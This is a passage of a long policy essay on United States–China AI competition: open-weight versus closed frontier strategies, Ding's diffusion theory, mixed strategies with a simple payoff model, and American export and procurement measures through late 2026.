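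The open letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, is the best-known American statement of this strategy. Its signatories say that the country's leadership should depend on a strong, open ecosystem that spreads into every sector, rather than on one frontier model. In the copy that Microsoft and Nvidia first circulated, they argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. Organisations could keep the most expensive models for the hardest problems and run smaller, specialised ones for everything else, while keeping control of their data and avoiding dependence on a single provider.

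The signatories concede that developers lose control of the weights they release, but argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find flaws in a model they can inspect. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid premature restrictions on open models.

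They also defend distillation as a common way to improve and evaluate models. They want specific legal and commercial remedies for unlawful extraction of value from closed models, not sweeping restrictions on the technique. Distillation matters for the platform strategy because American laboratories forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. An American start-up therefore often has a clearer legal right to learn from a model made in Beijing than from one made in San Francisco, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*.

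Besides Nvidia and Microsoft, the first signatories included Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and, although the letter was about American leadership, the French developer Mistral. OpenAI and Google signed the next day. Three days before OpenAI signed, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described it as sharing a position against open models with Anthropic. Amazon had signed by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

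Anthropic did not sign. *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) described it as left alone in defending a business model that OpenAI and Google still depend on. On 27 July Amodei said that he had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Anthropic repeated its requests on chips and distillation, and also asked for safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Foundation Capital thinks the testing request comes close to a ban. Whether it does depends on the test. If testers measure what a model can do after its safeguards are removed, a strong open model could fail where the same model behind an API would pass.

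Jensen Huang, who was running Nvidia when the letter came out, wrote, "The world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). The two can support each other, because closed models earn the money for the next advance while open ones reach users who cannot pay for closed ones. In August, the think tank Brookings (2026) also argued that American AI needs both, and that rules penalising open models would give other countries the lead in them.

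Huang's position has little bearing on whose open models the world should use, and the letter doesn't mention China. Nvidia can sell chips to companies that run Kimi as easily as to companies that run an American model. Two days before the letter, however, the Little Tech Association wrote to the White House on behalf of 179 start-ups and presented access to foreign open models as a matter of commercial survival, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. A policy of leaving open models alone could therefore make the United States the default supplier of chips and cloud services, and China the default supplier of models.

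### A trade for American open models

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 Manhattan Institute memo by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes a way to get more American open models. It begins by arguing that developers can't plan around American open releases because they are voluntary and one-off. Among releases with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of Chinese models have one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones. Some of the largest American open releases of 2026 started from Chinese models.

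The proposal links this problem to an antitrust exemption that the closed laboratories want. On 12 September Amodei asked for the exemption so that rival laboratories could discuss jointly slowing their work. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that within hours Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had each backed some version of the idea. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies worried that it would strengthen the largest companies.

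Gupta and his colleagues would protect laboratories from antitrust liability when they cooperate on security and against theft and distillation. Any laboratory that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had checked their risks. Gupta and his colleagues expect low prices to make this work, because competition among hosts already keeps Chinese open models cheap and would do the same for regular American releases.

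The memo acknowledges that only a narrow range of models would be good enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property. Timing narrows the range further. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that laboratories earn back a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. The memo cites an estimate that the best open Chinese models are four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks. If a laboratory needed five months of sales to recover its costs and Chinese developers were seven months behind, it would then have two months to publish before they caught up. If they were only four months behind, it would have to publish before recovering its costs to beat their models.

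A predictable schedule also has a drawback, because customers who know that a model will soon be free may wait for it. And if the laboratories used the safe harbour to slow frontier development, as Amodei wants, Chinese developers would have more time to overtake the older models that Americans were publishing. The laboratories could publish smaller models instead. An earlier proposal, *Position* (2025), would have required them to release small open versions after a set delay, but it was meant to help with safety oversight, and a model useful for research may be too weak to become anyone's default.

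### The signatories profit from open models

Many companies that signed the July letter would make money if policymakers followed it. Microsoft rents out the servers on which people run open models. Palantir had announced a partnership with Nvidia to build custom open-weight models for American government agencies, and its chief executive, Alex Karp, was complaining publicly about what closed laboratories charge. Foundation Capital, which has its own stake because it backs start-ups that buy models, writes that everyone in this fight is self-interested. It also reports that OpenAI had been lobbying against Chinese open models alongside Anthropic, and concludes that OpenAI gave up very little by signing.

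Closed laboratories have the opposite interest. Sacks has warned that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, thinks that many of the laboratories' safety concerns are sincere but that OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable to cheaper models.

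So the signatories' motives are weak evidence of whether their argument is right. The strategy depends on those motives in one respect, because it works only if someone profits enough from free models to keep paying for new ones. The more serious problem is that most of the signatories want to use strong open models, but few have offered to pay for a frontier one, and each would benefit if another company spent the money.

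### Linux, Android and the cost of training

The signatories base much of their case on history. They point out that open-source software now runs most of the internet and supports the American military. Stout adds the example of Linux, a free alternative to Windows and macOS. It became the basis for Android and much of the cloud-computing industry, and companies earned their money from the services and applications built on top of it.

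Thousands of people can improve Linux a little at a time, and each accepted change goes into the shared version. Improvements to model weights are harder to combine. If someone fine-tunes Qwen for Japanese law, Alibaba can't simply merge that work with everyone else's to produce the next Qwen, so it has to pay for another training run. Outside developers do help by finding faults and writing faster software to run the model, but their work doesn't cover the cost of the chips.

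Android is a closer parallel because one rich company pays for most of its development. Google publishes the core code and earns money from advertising and its app store. But it kept the app store proprietary, which gave it much of its influence over phone makers. This suggests that a country that gave away its models would still need to control something else valuable.

Ball takes the cost problem further and argues that open-weight models discourage investment in the frontier. Stout replies that if customers will pay for frontier capability, free substitutes are little threat, and if they won't, the extra capability isn't worth its price. This would be a good answer if customers kept paying the premium, but they may stop once a free equivalent appears. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $250 million a month after running costs until that happens. It needs four months to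 break even. If the equivalent arrives after three, the developer loses $250 million, even though customers thought the model was well worth the price. Investors who expect this will put less into the next one.

Foundation Capital largely accepts that American laboratories would lose too much revenue by publishing their best work. Chinese laboratories give up less by publishing, since they earn much less from API sales at home and have trouble selling to Western companies. The firm therefore proposes that the American government spend $10 billion a year for five years, split among ten model-building projects at groups of universities. It compares the $50 billion total to what Congress committed to semiconductors in the CHIPS and Science Act.

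A billion dollars a year would not take any of these projects to the frontier. Foundation Capital thinks they don't need to get there, because most businesses need a model that is good enough, cheap to run and open to improvement. That fits the Strong and Cheap example, in which the weaker product won on price. But the quality gap in that example stayed constant, and a university model would have to keep up with Chinese open models that improve every few months. The government would therefore probably have to keep paying after the fifth year.

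## Views that reject the choice: adoption at home and a mixed strategy

Both strategies focus on what a country builds before its rivals or sells abroad. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks a country gains more lasting power from how widely its own companies use a technology, whoever invented it. Other writers accept parts of all three views and want the government to pursue several aims at once.

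### Ding's theory of diffusion

Economic historians call steam power, electricity and computing general-purpose technologies. Such technologies keep improving, have uses in most industries, and pay off only after people have invented other things to go with them. The technology publisher O'Reilly cites the economist Paul David's example of electric motors. When factories first electrified, they replaced the steam engine with one big motor but kept the old shafts and belts, and productivity barely rose. The gains came decades later, when engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor around the flow of work.

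Ding argues that economic power shifts to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through most of its economy faster than its rivals. This raises productivity in many industries over several decades, and the country can turn the extra wealth into military strength and influence. He contrasts this with an older view he calls the leading-sector theory, in which the country that dominates invention in a fast-growing new industry collects monopoly profits, and the industry's suppliers and customers grow too. A government that believes the older theory will pay for elite research and guard its inventions, much as the advocates of concentration want to do with frontier models.

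He thinks the speed of diffusion depends mainly on "skill infrastructure", meaning the schools, training programmes and technical standards that produce large numbers of competent engineers. The engineers need not be brilliant, but there must be enough of them to adapt the technology to every trade.

The two theories often predict the same winner, because the country that invents something has a head start in using it. Ding's cases help distinguish the theories because in several of them one country led in invention and another in use.

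### Britain, Germany, the United States and Japan

Ding (2024), in *The Innovation Fallacy*, follows more recent research that credits Britain's rise between about 1780 and 1840 to the spread of iron machinery through many industries, where historians used to credit its inventors and cotton mills. Britain's rivals had better colleges for training expert scientists and engineers, but Britain had mechanics' institutes, which taught applied mechanics to a much wider group of people, partly through night lectures. The case suggests that the average level of technical skill can matter more than the quality of the elite.

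Between 1870 and 1914 Germany led the world in chemicals and had excellent research institutions, but the United States, which spread its methods more widely, overtook Britain as the most productive economy. American firms used machine tools to produce interchangeable parts for sewing machines, bicycles and many other goods, though they did not make the most sophisticated machinery. By 1907 they had more than twice as much horsepower per manufacturing worker as British or German firms. Land-grant universities trained mechanical engineers across the country, and engineers agreed on standard screw threads. Even in chemistry, Americans were better at applying basic processes to glassmaking, food processing and oil refining.

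Japan is the hardest case for the leading-sector theory. In the 1980s it won large shares of the markets for consumer electronics and important semiconductor components, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. In ChinaTalk's *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding said that Japan reached about 90% of American productivity before stalling in the 1990s. He grants that fiscal and monetary policy played a part, but he emphasises Japan's slower adoption of computers. Its centralised universities trained too few software engineers, while American universities quickly built new computer science courses and attracted students from abroad.

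The Soviet Union fits the same pattern. It had plenty of scientists, spent heavily on research and launched Sputnik, but its planned economy did not spread computers widely. CSIS's *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious About the AI* adds the example of early cars. French and German engineers made most of the first improvements, but their cars stayed expensive and there were few good roads, so Europe's lead produced only a niche market.

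### The diffusion marathon

Ding applied the theory to AI in *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (RAND, 30 September 2025). He argued that American security officials were training for a sprint, in which the first country to build AGI wins within a few years. He expects a "diffusion marathon" instead, in which the United States and China spend decades working AI into their economies. In the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), he said that this race has no obvious finish line and depends on whether breakthroughs reach small firms in places like Qinghai or Iowa.

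Most of the RAND paper is a plan for a national diffusion strategy. Ding has publicly proposed diffusion measures for several years. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) asked senators to help community colleges train AI workers and to fund applied technology centres, which test products and do development work for firms too small to have their own laboratories. He has also recommended field services that send experienced specialists into small factories, vouchers that help small companies learn from leading ones, and wider access to compute for ordinary universities and businesses. He would end some current policies, such as refusing visas to Chinese graduate students. He doesn't oppose spending on frontier research, but thinks officials turn to it too quickly.

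The Trump administration's AI plan identified slow adoption as a bottleneck. But Ding told the newspaper that this was like treating a sprained ankle while the patient bled to death, because he thought the administration's other policies had done far more damage to diffusion.

Ding and the platform strategy both use the word "diffusion", but they define success differently. If American companies supplied 80% of the world's AI and American hospitals and factories used it badly, the platform strategy would have succeeded and Ding's would have failed. Ding also cares less about where the technology comes from. In his testimony, he cited an estimate that rich countries owed 93% of their productivity gains to knowledge from abroad. So a cheap Chinese open-weight model could help the United States in the marathon if it got small American firms to use AI, even while it took customers from American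 developers.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, written for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, Graylin argues for both adoption at home and cooperation with China. He draws on the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. He compares superintelligence to the stag and practical adoption to the hares, and thinks the United States is going after the stag by itself. He would have both countries concentrate on adoption now and pursue superintelligence jointly later. Advocates of a closed frontier could accept the game's logic and still disagree, because they believe one country can reach superintelligence alone.

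### How far the theory reaches

The historical evidence covers only three industrial revolutions and a handful of countries, and those countries differed in far more than their engineering schools. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) assess the book on which most of this argument rests in a roundtable, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. David Kang thinks Japan was never likely to match an economy with a much larger population, however many software engineers it trained. Ding answers that the challenge was real, because Japan's total output reached 71% of America's in the early 1990s, and its output per person about 85%. That is a fair reply to Kang, but it doesn't show that computers made the difference. Ding's book also has a statistical chapter on software skills and computerisation in a wider set of countries, which strengthens the evidence that training leads to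 adoption more than the evidence that adoption leads to great-power status. Ding told the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025) that he was not offering a complete explanation of Britain's rise.

Daniel Drezner makes two criticisms that matter more for policy. The first is that people recognise a general-purpose technology mostly in hindsight, so a government might spend twenty years training engineers for the wrong one. Ding replies that researchers can spot candidates early, for instance by counting how many different fields of patents use a technology's vocabulary, and few people now doubt that AI is a general-purpose technology. Drezner's second criticism, that Ding's book contains no trade-offs, is harder to answer. Ding shows that diffusion is valuable, but a government also needs to know how much frontier research to give up for it.

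Parts of his assessment of the present are now out of date. In 2023 he told the Senate that China had a "diffusion deficit". It ranked 83rd in the world on a 2017 index of access to digital technology, 67 places behind the United States, and only 29 of its universities met a basic standard for training AI engineers, against 159 American ones. He also repeated a judgement that Chinese language models trailed by "years, not months". Kimi K3 shows how much has changed at the frontier since then. In January 2026 the Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) put China possibly years ahead in deployment, so even people who think adoption decides the contest can disagree about which country is winning.

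The deepest doubt is whether AI resembles earlier technologies. A steam engine could pump water out of the mine that supplied its coal, and computers help engineers design chips, but people still did the inventing. If AI takes over much of the research that produces its successors, the country leading at the frontier might pull away long before diffusion is complete. In the roundtable, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise the related possibility that AI could drive its own diffusion by replacing workers quickly. Factories needed decades to reorganise around electric motors, but a model that could rewrite a company's software and retrain its staff would speed up adoption and make a large stock of ordinary engineers less important.

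This could help Ding's case as well as hurt it. If AI speeds up adoption but not invention, using AI still matters more than leading at the frontier. His theory is weakest if AI speeds up invention and the leader can keep the results to itself. Ding also told the senators that his argument was mainly about economic growth, and that a focus on innovation might be right for military power.

### Spreading the bets

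Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, and Jim Mitre of RAND think the United States has to compete in several ways at once. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races with China:

1. to innovate, which includes the race for AGI;
2. to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies;
3. to bring it into the economy while managing the disruption;
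4. to shape the AI stack that the rest of the world uses;
5. to the bottom on safety, which both countries should try not to run.

Kahl and Mitre believe the United States has a narrow lead in developing advanced models but a more precarious position in using them at home and spreading them abroad. Chinese models are only months behind, so they expect the advantage to go to whoever uses the technology best. But American security agencies buy slowly and lack early access to new models, and China installs more industrial robots than any other country. American investors prefer rich countries, which leaves room for subsidised Chinese systems in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Competition also tempts both sides to cut corners on safety, so Kahl and Mitre want them to share information about AI accidents, much as Washington and Moscow worked together to manage some nuclear risks during the Cold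 War.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (RAND, 6 July), calls the five races a pentathlon and asks what happens if AI accidents become common. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which holds that complex, tightly connected systems will occasionally fail whatever their operators do. Jackson therefore argues that a country should try to maximise the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. He notes that Ding's RAND paper covers what diffusion requires, but not how to compete in the riskier world that successful diffusion would create.

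In Jackson's illustration, a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI has accident costs 5% lower than the winner's and eventually overtakes it. How long this takes depends heavily on the size of those costs. As an invented example, suppose each country gains 100 a year from advanced AI, the winner starts two years earlier, and accidents cost the winner 90 a year. Accidents cost the runner-up 85.5, so it nets 14.5 a year to the winner's 10, and its total passes the winner's about six and a half years after the winner starts. If accidents cost the winner only 50 a year, this takes 42 years.

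Resilience therefore beats a head start within a useful time only if accidents cancel out most of the gains from AI. The illustration also assumes that neither country's yearly gains grow, but a winner that invested its early gains in better AI could stay ahead permanently. Jackson's advice is still sound as insurance, because much of it would cost little compared with a frontier training run, and because local governments, infrastructure operators and companies can act on it without waiting for the federal government.

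*Superpowers and AGI* (27 August 2026), by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), starts from the main premise of those who favor concentration, that AGI is imminent or already exists. It still recommends a mixed strategy, arguing that the country that has AGI would not automatically dominate. That country would have to use AGI for valuable tasks, more cheaply than the alternatives, which could sometimes be unworkable. CNAS traces five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects at home and abroad. Some of these could weaken the country that built the AGI.

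CNAS therefore wants Washington to balance its near-term and long-term bets, keep American technology out of China's AI programme, and offer other countries AI that respects their own choices. It also wants Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first. This is a sensible hedge, but it works only if a country that is behind can catch up, in which case China could also reverse-engineer or steal American AGI.

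*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a separate RAND study by Mazarr and Agachi (2025), compares six model strategies and looks for "no-regret" steps that could be the foundation of any of them.

The main objection to all these plans is that they can let a government avoid choosing. Kahl and Mitre ask for massive computing power for the laboratories, tax credits for AI in factories, and cloud access for developing countries. An official with one more data centre to allocate can't tell from a list of five races where it should go. Dividing compute can also cause a delay that is large compared with the lead. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that rate continues, a country that moves half of its training chips to serving customers falls back by about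 eight months at the frontier, and one that moves a fifth falls back by two to three months. In April 2026, Bessent put the whole American lead at three to six months.

The objection has less force against measures that need few chips. Community colleges, for example, mainly need teachers. The armed forces could gain a good deal from faster approvals, since Graylin reports that approving a model for classified work can take more than a year. But the conflict returns when such measures succeed, because answering new users' requests takes chips.

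### Eight possible worlds

Ding's example of a sprinter was Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who had spoken of AGI with "God-like powers". By early 2026 Sullivan was arguing that the right strategy depends on facts nobody yet knows. He made the case in *Foreign Affairs* with Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who used to build AI systems for the government. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reprints the article.

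They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or stay "bounded and jagged", meaning that it hits limits and remains much better at some tasks than others. They also ask whether rivals can copy a breakthrough quickly, and whether China is racing for the frontier or waiting to imitate. With two possible answers each, these three questions produce eight possible worlds.

| AI progress | Copying | China | Strategy that fits |
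|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Concentrate: perhaps a new Manhattan Project, with the tightest export controls and security |
| Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Guard the lead without emergency measures, and slow down for safety if necessary |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively, and harden cyber and biological defences |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a short lead to build defences, and export before China does |
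| Bounded | Hard | Racing | Fund research steadily, and push adoption at home and abroad |
| Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead for safety and growth at home, and export selectively |
| Bounded | Easy | Racing | Compete on platforms: finance data centres abroad and release safe models openly |
| Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Let expected revenue guide investment, and make allied systems the default |

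Full concentration fits only the first world, and even there Sullivan and Feldman leave open whether one project or several competing laboratories would reach superintelligence faster. The eight worlds are not equally likely, so fitting only one of them doesn't give concentration a one-in-eight chance of being right. Which world holds can also change. If the United States reached superintelligence while China held back, Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing overnight. American policy also affects how hard copying is. Export controls become much less useful if China can make its own chips, but they can still delay China if it catches up through distillation or theft.

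Sullivan and Feldman tell officials to pick the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then look for policies that work in several worlds or that a government can reverse. They want officials to be especially careful about the worlds where a mistake would do the most harm. This is good advice, and it forces people to state their assumptions. But it doesn't settle the argument between Aschenbrenner and Sacks, because each could use this method and find that his own strategy suits the world he expects.

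### How likely must a lasting lead be?

A simple calculation shows what they would have to disagree about. Let $p$ be the probability that a country concentrating on the frontier gains a lasting lead. The payoffs below are invented, in arbitrary units, and cover everything a country cares about, including wealth and security.

| | Lead would last | Lead would fade |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrate on the frontier** | 100 | 10 |
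| **Compete on platforms** | 20 | 40 |

A country that concentrates and sees its lead fade has good models but has lost customers, so it gets 10. A country that competes on platforms gets 40 if nobody can keep a lead. If a lead would have lasted, it gets only 20, because it has missed the larger prize. Concentration is worth $100p + 10(1-p)$ on average, and platform competition is worth $20p + 40(1-p)$. The two are equal at

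$$p^* = \frac{40-10}{(40-10)+(100-20)} = \frac{30}{110} \approx 27\%$$

The numerator is what the country loses by concentrating if the lead fades, and the second bracket in the denominator is what it gains if the lead lasts. The country should concentrate if the probability that the lead lasts is above 27%, and compete on platforms if it is below. Changing one payoff at a time moves the threshold a long way.

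| Change | Concentrate if $p$ is above |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| A lasting lead is worth 300 instead of 100 | 10% |
| The best models keep customers anyway, so a faded lead is worth 30 | 11% |
| The rival takes the lasting lead, which leaves the platform country at −100 | 13% |
| Customers stay with the platform for decades, so it is worth 80 | 47% |
| Seeking a lasting lead brings a one-in-four chance of a war worth −200 | 86% |

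The last row replaces 100 with an average of 25, which shows roughly how much depends on Aschenbrenner's own warning that a rival might strike first. The second row has the opposite effect, with no obvious limit. Someone who values a lasting lead at 10,000 should concentrate even if the chance is only 0.3%. There is good reason to distrust that conclusion, because it comes almost entirely from a number that nobody can check. The third row is easier to test, because it depends on whether customers choose the best model or one that is good enough.

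With the same numbers, the case for a mixed strategy depends on how much a half-strength effort can achieve. If splitting the chips evenly simply gave the average of the two rows, 60 if a lead would last and 25 if it would fade, the mixture would protect the country against a bad guess but never beat the better of the two pure strategies. But the first chips given to either aim may be worth more than the last. If the mixture earned 70 and 32, it would be the best choice for any $p$ between about 14% and 42%. If it earned only 30 and 25, because a half-strength frontier effort arrived too late to win, it would not be the best choice at any probability. So supporters of a mixed strategy have to show that a country can do the frontier work at half strength and still get most of its value.

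Nobody can observe these payoffs directly, but evidence bears on most of them. The value of $p$ depends on how far behind Chinese developers are, how quickly they copy new methods, whether Beijing is racing for AGI, and whether a lead of some months can grow into lasting economic or military power, a question RAND economists have tried to model. The value of the platform depends on which models people use, who earns money from them, and how hard it is to switch. Evidence about the chance of a disaster under either strategy would come from what attackers do with open weights, how well laboratories protect closed ones, and whether developers in a close race skip their safety tests.

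## What the United States and China are doing

Commentators' frequent claim that America is betting on closed AGI and China on open platforms is roughly true of the two countries' companies. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wrote in September that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, including Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, and that they generally trailed the best closed American models. But the companies had their own reasons for these choices, and a government commits itself to little by praising what its companies already do. A government's spending and the requirements it imposes against its companies' interests are better evidence of its aims.

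### Washington's plan to export AI

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) encourages open-source and open-weight AI. It calls for "leading open models founded on American values" (FedScoop, 2025), which the administration thought could become global standards in parts of business and in academic research. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) describes this support as unexpected, because some officials worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared. But the plan leaves each developer to decide whether to publish a model.

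On 23 July 2025, the day the plan was launched, President Trump signed an order telling the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems. ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* lists five layers in a full package: hardware, data systems, models, security and applications for particular industries. The administration now calls this the American SI Exports Program because it writes "super intelligence" instead of AI in official documents. The program clearly follows the platform strategy, and the models need not be open. Shortly before the first selection, the Wall Street Journal expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be among the companies chosen, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI*.

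The programme has moved slowly, and almost sixteen months after the order its main result was a list of approved sellers. Companies submitted 78 proposals between April and June 2026, and on 16 November the department selected 33 consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM. The consortia get faster handling of export licences, priority access to federal financing, and help from American officials in finding buyers. Selection is not an export contract, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*.

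In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could end up approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. This concern has some merit, since Microsoft and IBM were selling abroad long before the order. Another application route, due to open on 30 November, is for groups formed around a specific foreign deal. This should make the results easier to count, but companies will naturally bring deals they have already found.

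The administration has also tried to organise the countries that supply the AI stack. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that in August the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies in Pax Silica, the American-led supply coalition. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Washington needs such partners because America's dominance in advanced AI chips depends on foreign manufacturers and on single suppliers of some equipment and materials in Asia and Europe, while China could cut off supplies of raw materials, magnets and batteries.

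### Chip controls that keep changing

Chip controls are the clearest case of American officials overruling American companies, since Nvidia wants to sell to China. They mainly serve the frontier strategy, because they limit the computing power a rival can use to train models. But the government has tightened and loosened them several times.

| Date | Decision | Chinese access to advanced American chips |
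|---|---|---|
| October 2022 and 2023 | The Biden administration restricts exports of AI chips and chipmaking tools | Tighter |
| January 2025 | It issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter on paper |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser, because renting chips abroad appears legal |
| December 2025 | It agrees to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers | Looser on paper |
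| November 2026 | It requires licences for chips in data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies | Tighter |

The December 2025 decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but none had shipped. American hesitation doesn't fully explain the delay, because Beijing had limited imports of the H200 to favour its own chipmakers, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026).

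Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced American chips could still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, as data centres there sold computing power to customers in China. The 2023 rule banned exports "for an entity" based in China, but did not make clear whether that included renting. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Chinese companies could still rent enough computing power below the threshold to serve customers, but far too little for a frontier training run.

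In announcing the rule, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale interprets this as a sign of a split between agencies, and notes that BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover computing power sold as a service. The bureau now maintains that the 2023 rule had prohibited the practice all along.

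The department filed the rule on the same day it announced the 33 export consortia. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the kind of markets the consortia hope to win. But it exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The rule therefore helps the United States sell cloud services there, though it makes selling chips harder. The licence requirement also makes consortium membership more valuable, because members' applications get priority.

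The rule also abolished the export classification for AI model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Biden administration had created that classification in January 2025 to control the weights of the most advanced closed models. A government committed to closed AGI would have had good reason to keep it. Officials can still restrict a particular model, as they did in June with temporary export controls on Claude Fable 5.

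Congress may make the controls harder to reverse. After a scandal at Nvidia in November, members of both parties tried to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently stop China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported including restrictions of some kind, according to Lau and colleagues.

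### Chinese models in America

American policy on Chinese models is much less developed. The White House's August 2026 testing framework is voluntary and excludes open models, so it doesn't require any testing before an American company uses a Chinese open-weight model. In the same month, the White House published a national security strategy for science and technology that named 15 critical areas. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, found that the strategy lists 12 subfields under AI and autonomy but never mentions open weights or open-source software. The omission may mean little, because the lists are not exhaustive and the White House still owed a separate AI plan, but it contrasts sharply with the Action Plan's enthusiasm for open models a year earlier.

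The firmest measure applies only to DeepSeek. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove any they had, including other companies' tools built on its models. The order is dated 24 July, but the government did not publish it until 20 October. National security systems come under separate authorities, and the homeland security secretary will review the order every year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). An agency that wants an exception needs a "compelling justification", such as a mission it could not otherwise carry out. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* reports that the order names no other Chinese developer, even though officials have similar worries about Moonshot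 and Alibaba.

The main reason for the order is that DeepSeek stores data on servers in China, where the authorities can demand it. This is a good reason to ban DeepSeek's own app, but it doesn't apply to an agency that runs the published weights on its own machines. For that case the department argues that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but the research it cites found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Two House committees nevertheless recommended extending the ban to all Chinese-developed models, Mint reports.

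The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, H.R. 10152, would do more to support American alternatives. It was introduced on 27 August (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10152 (119th)*, 2026), and a House subcommittee passed it on 1 September. According to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans (*Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026), the bill would direct the Commerce Department to identify what stops people adopting American open models, coordinate with the companies that make them, and publish assessments of the risks of Chinese ones. The department would also have to compare the two countries' models on cost and performance, which could make the American models look worse. The provisions Evans lists include no subsidy.

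*Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a commentary in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, accuses the bill's sponsors of a double standard for promoting American open models while publicising the dangers of foreign ones. The bill has gone no further than the subcommittee, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new members take their seats in January 2027. Other AI bills have also stalled. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills the House Science Committee approved in July had reached the House floor.

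### Several races in China

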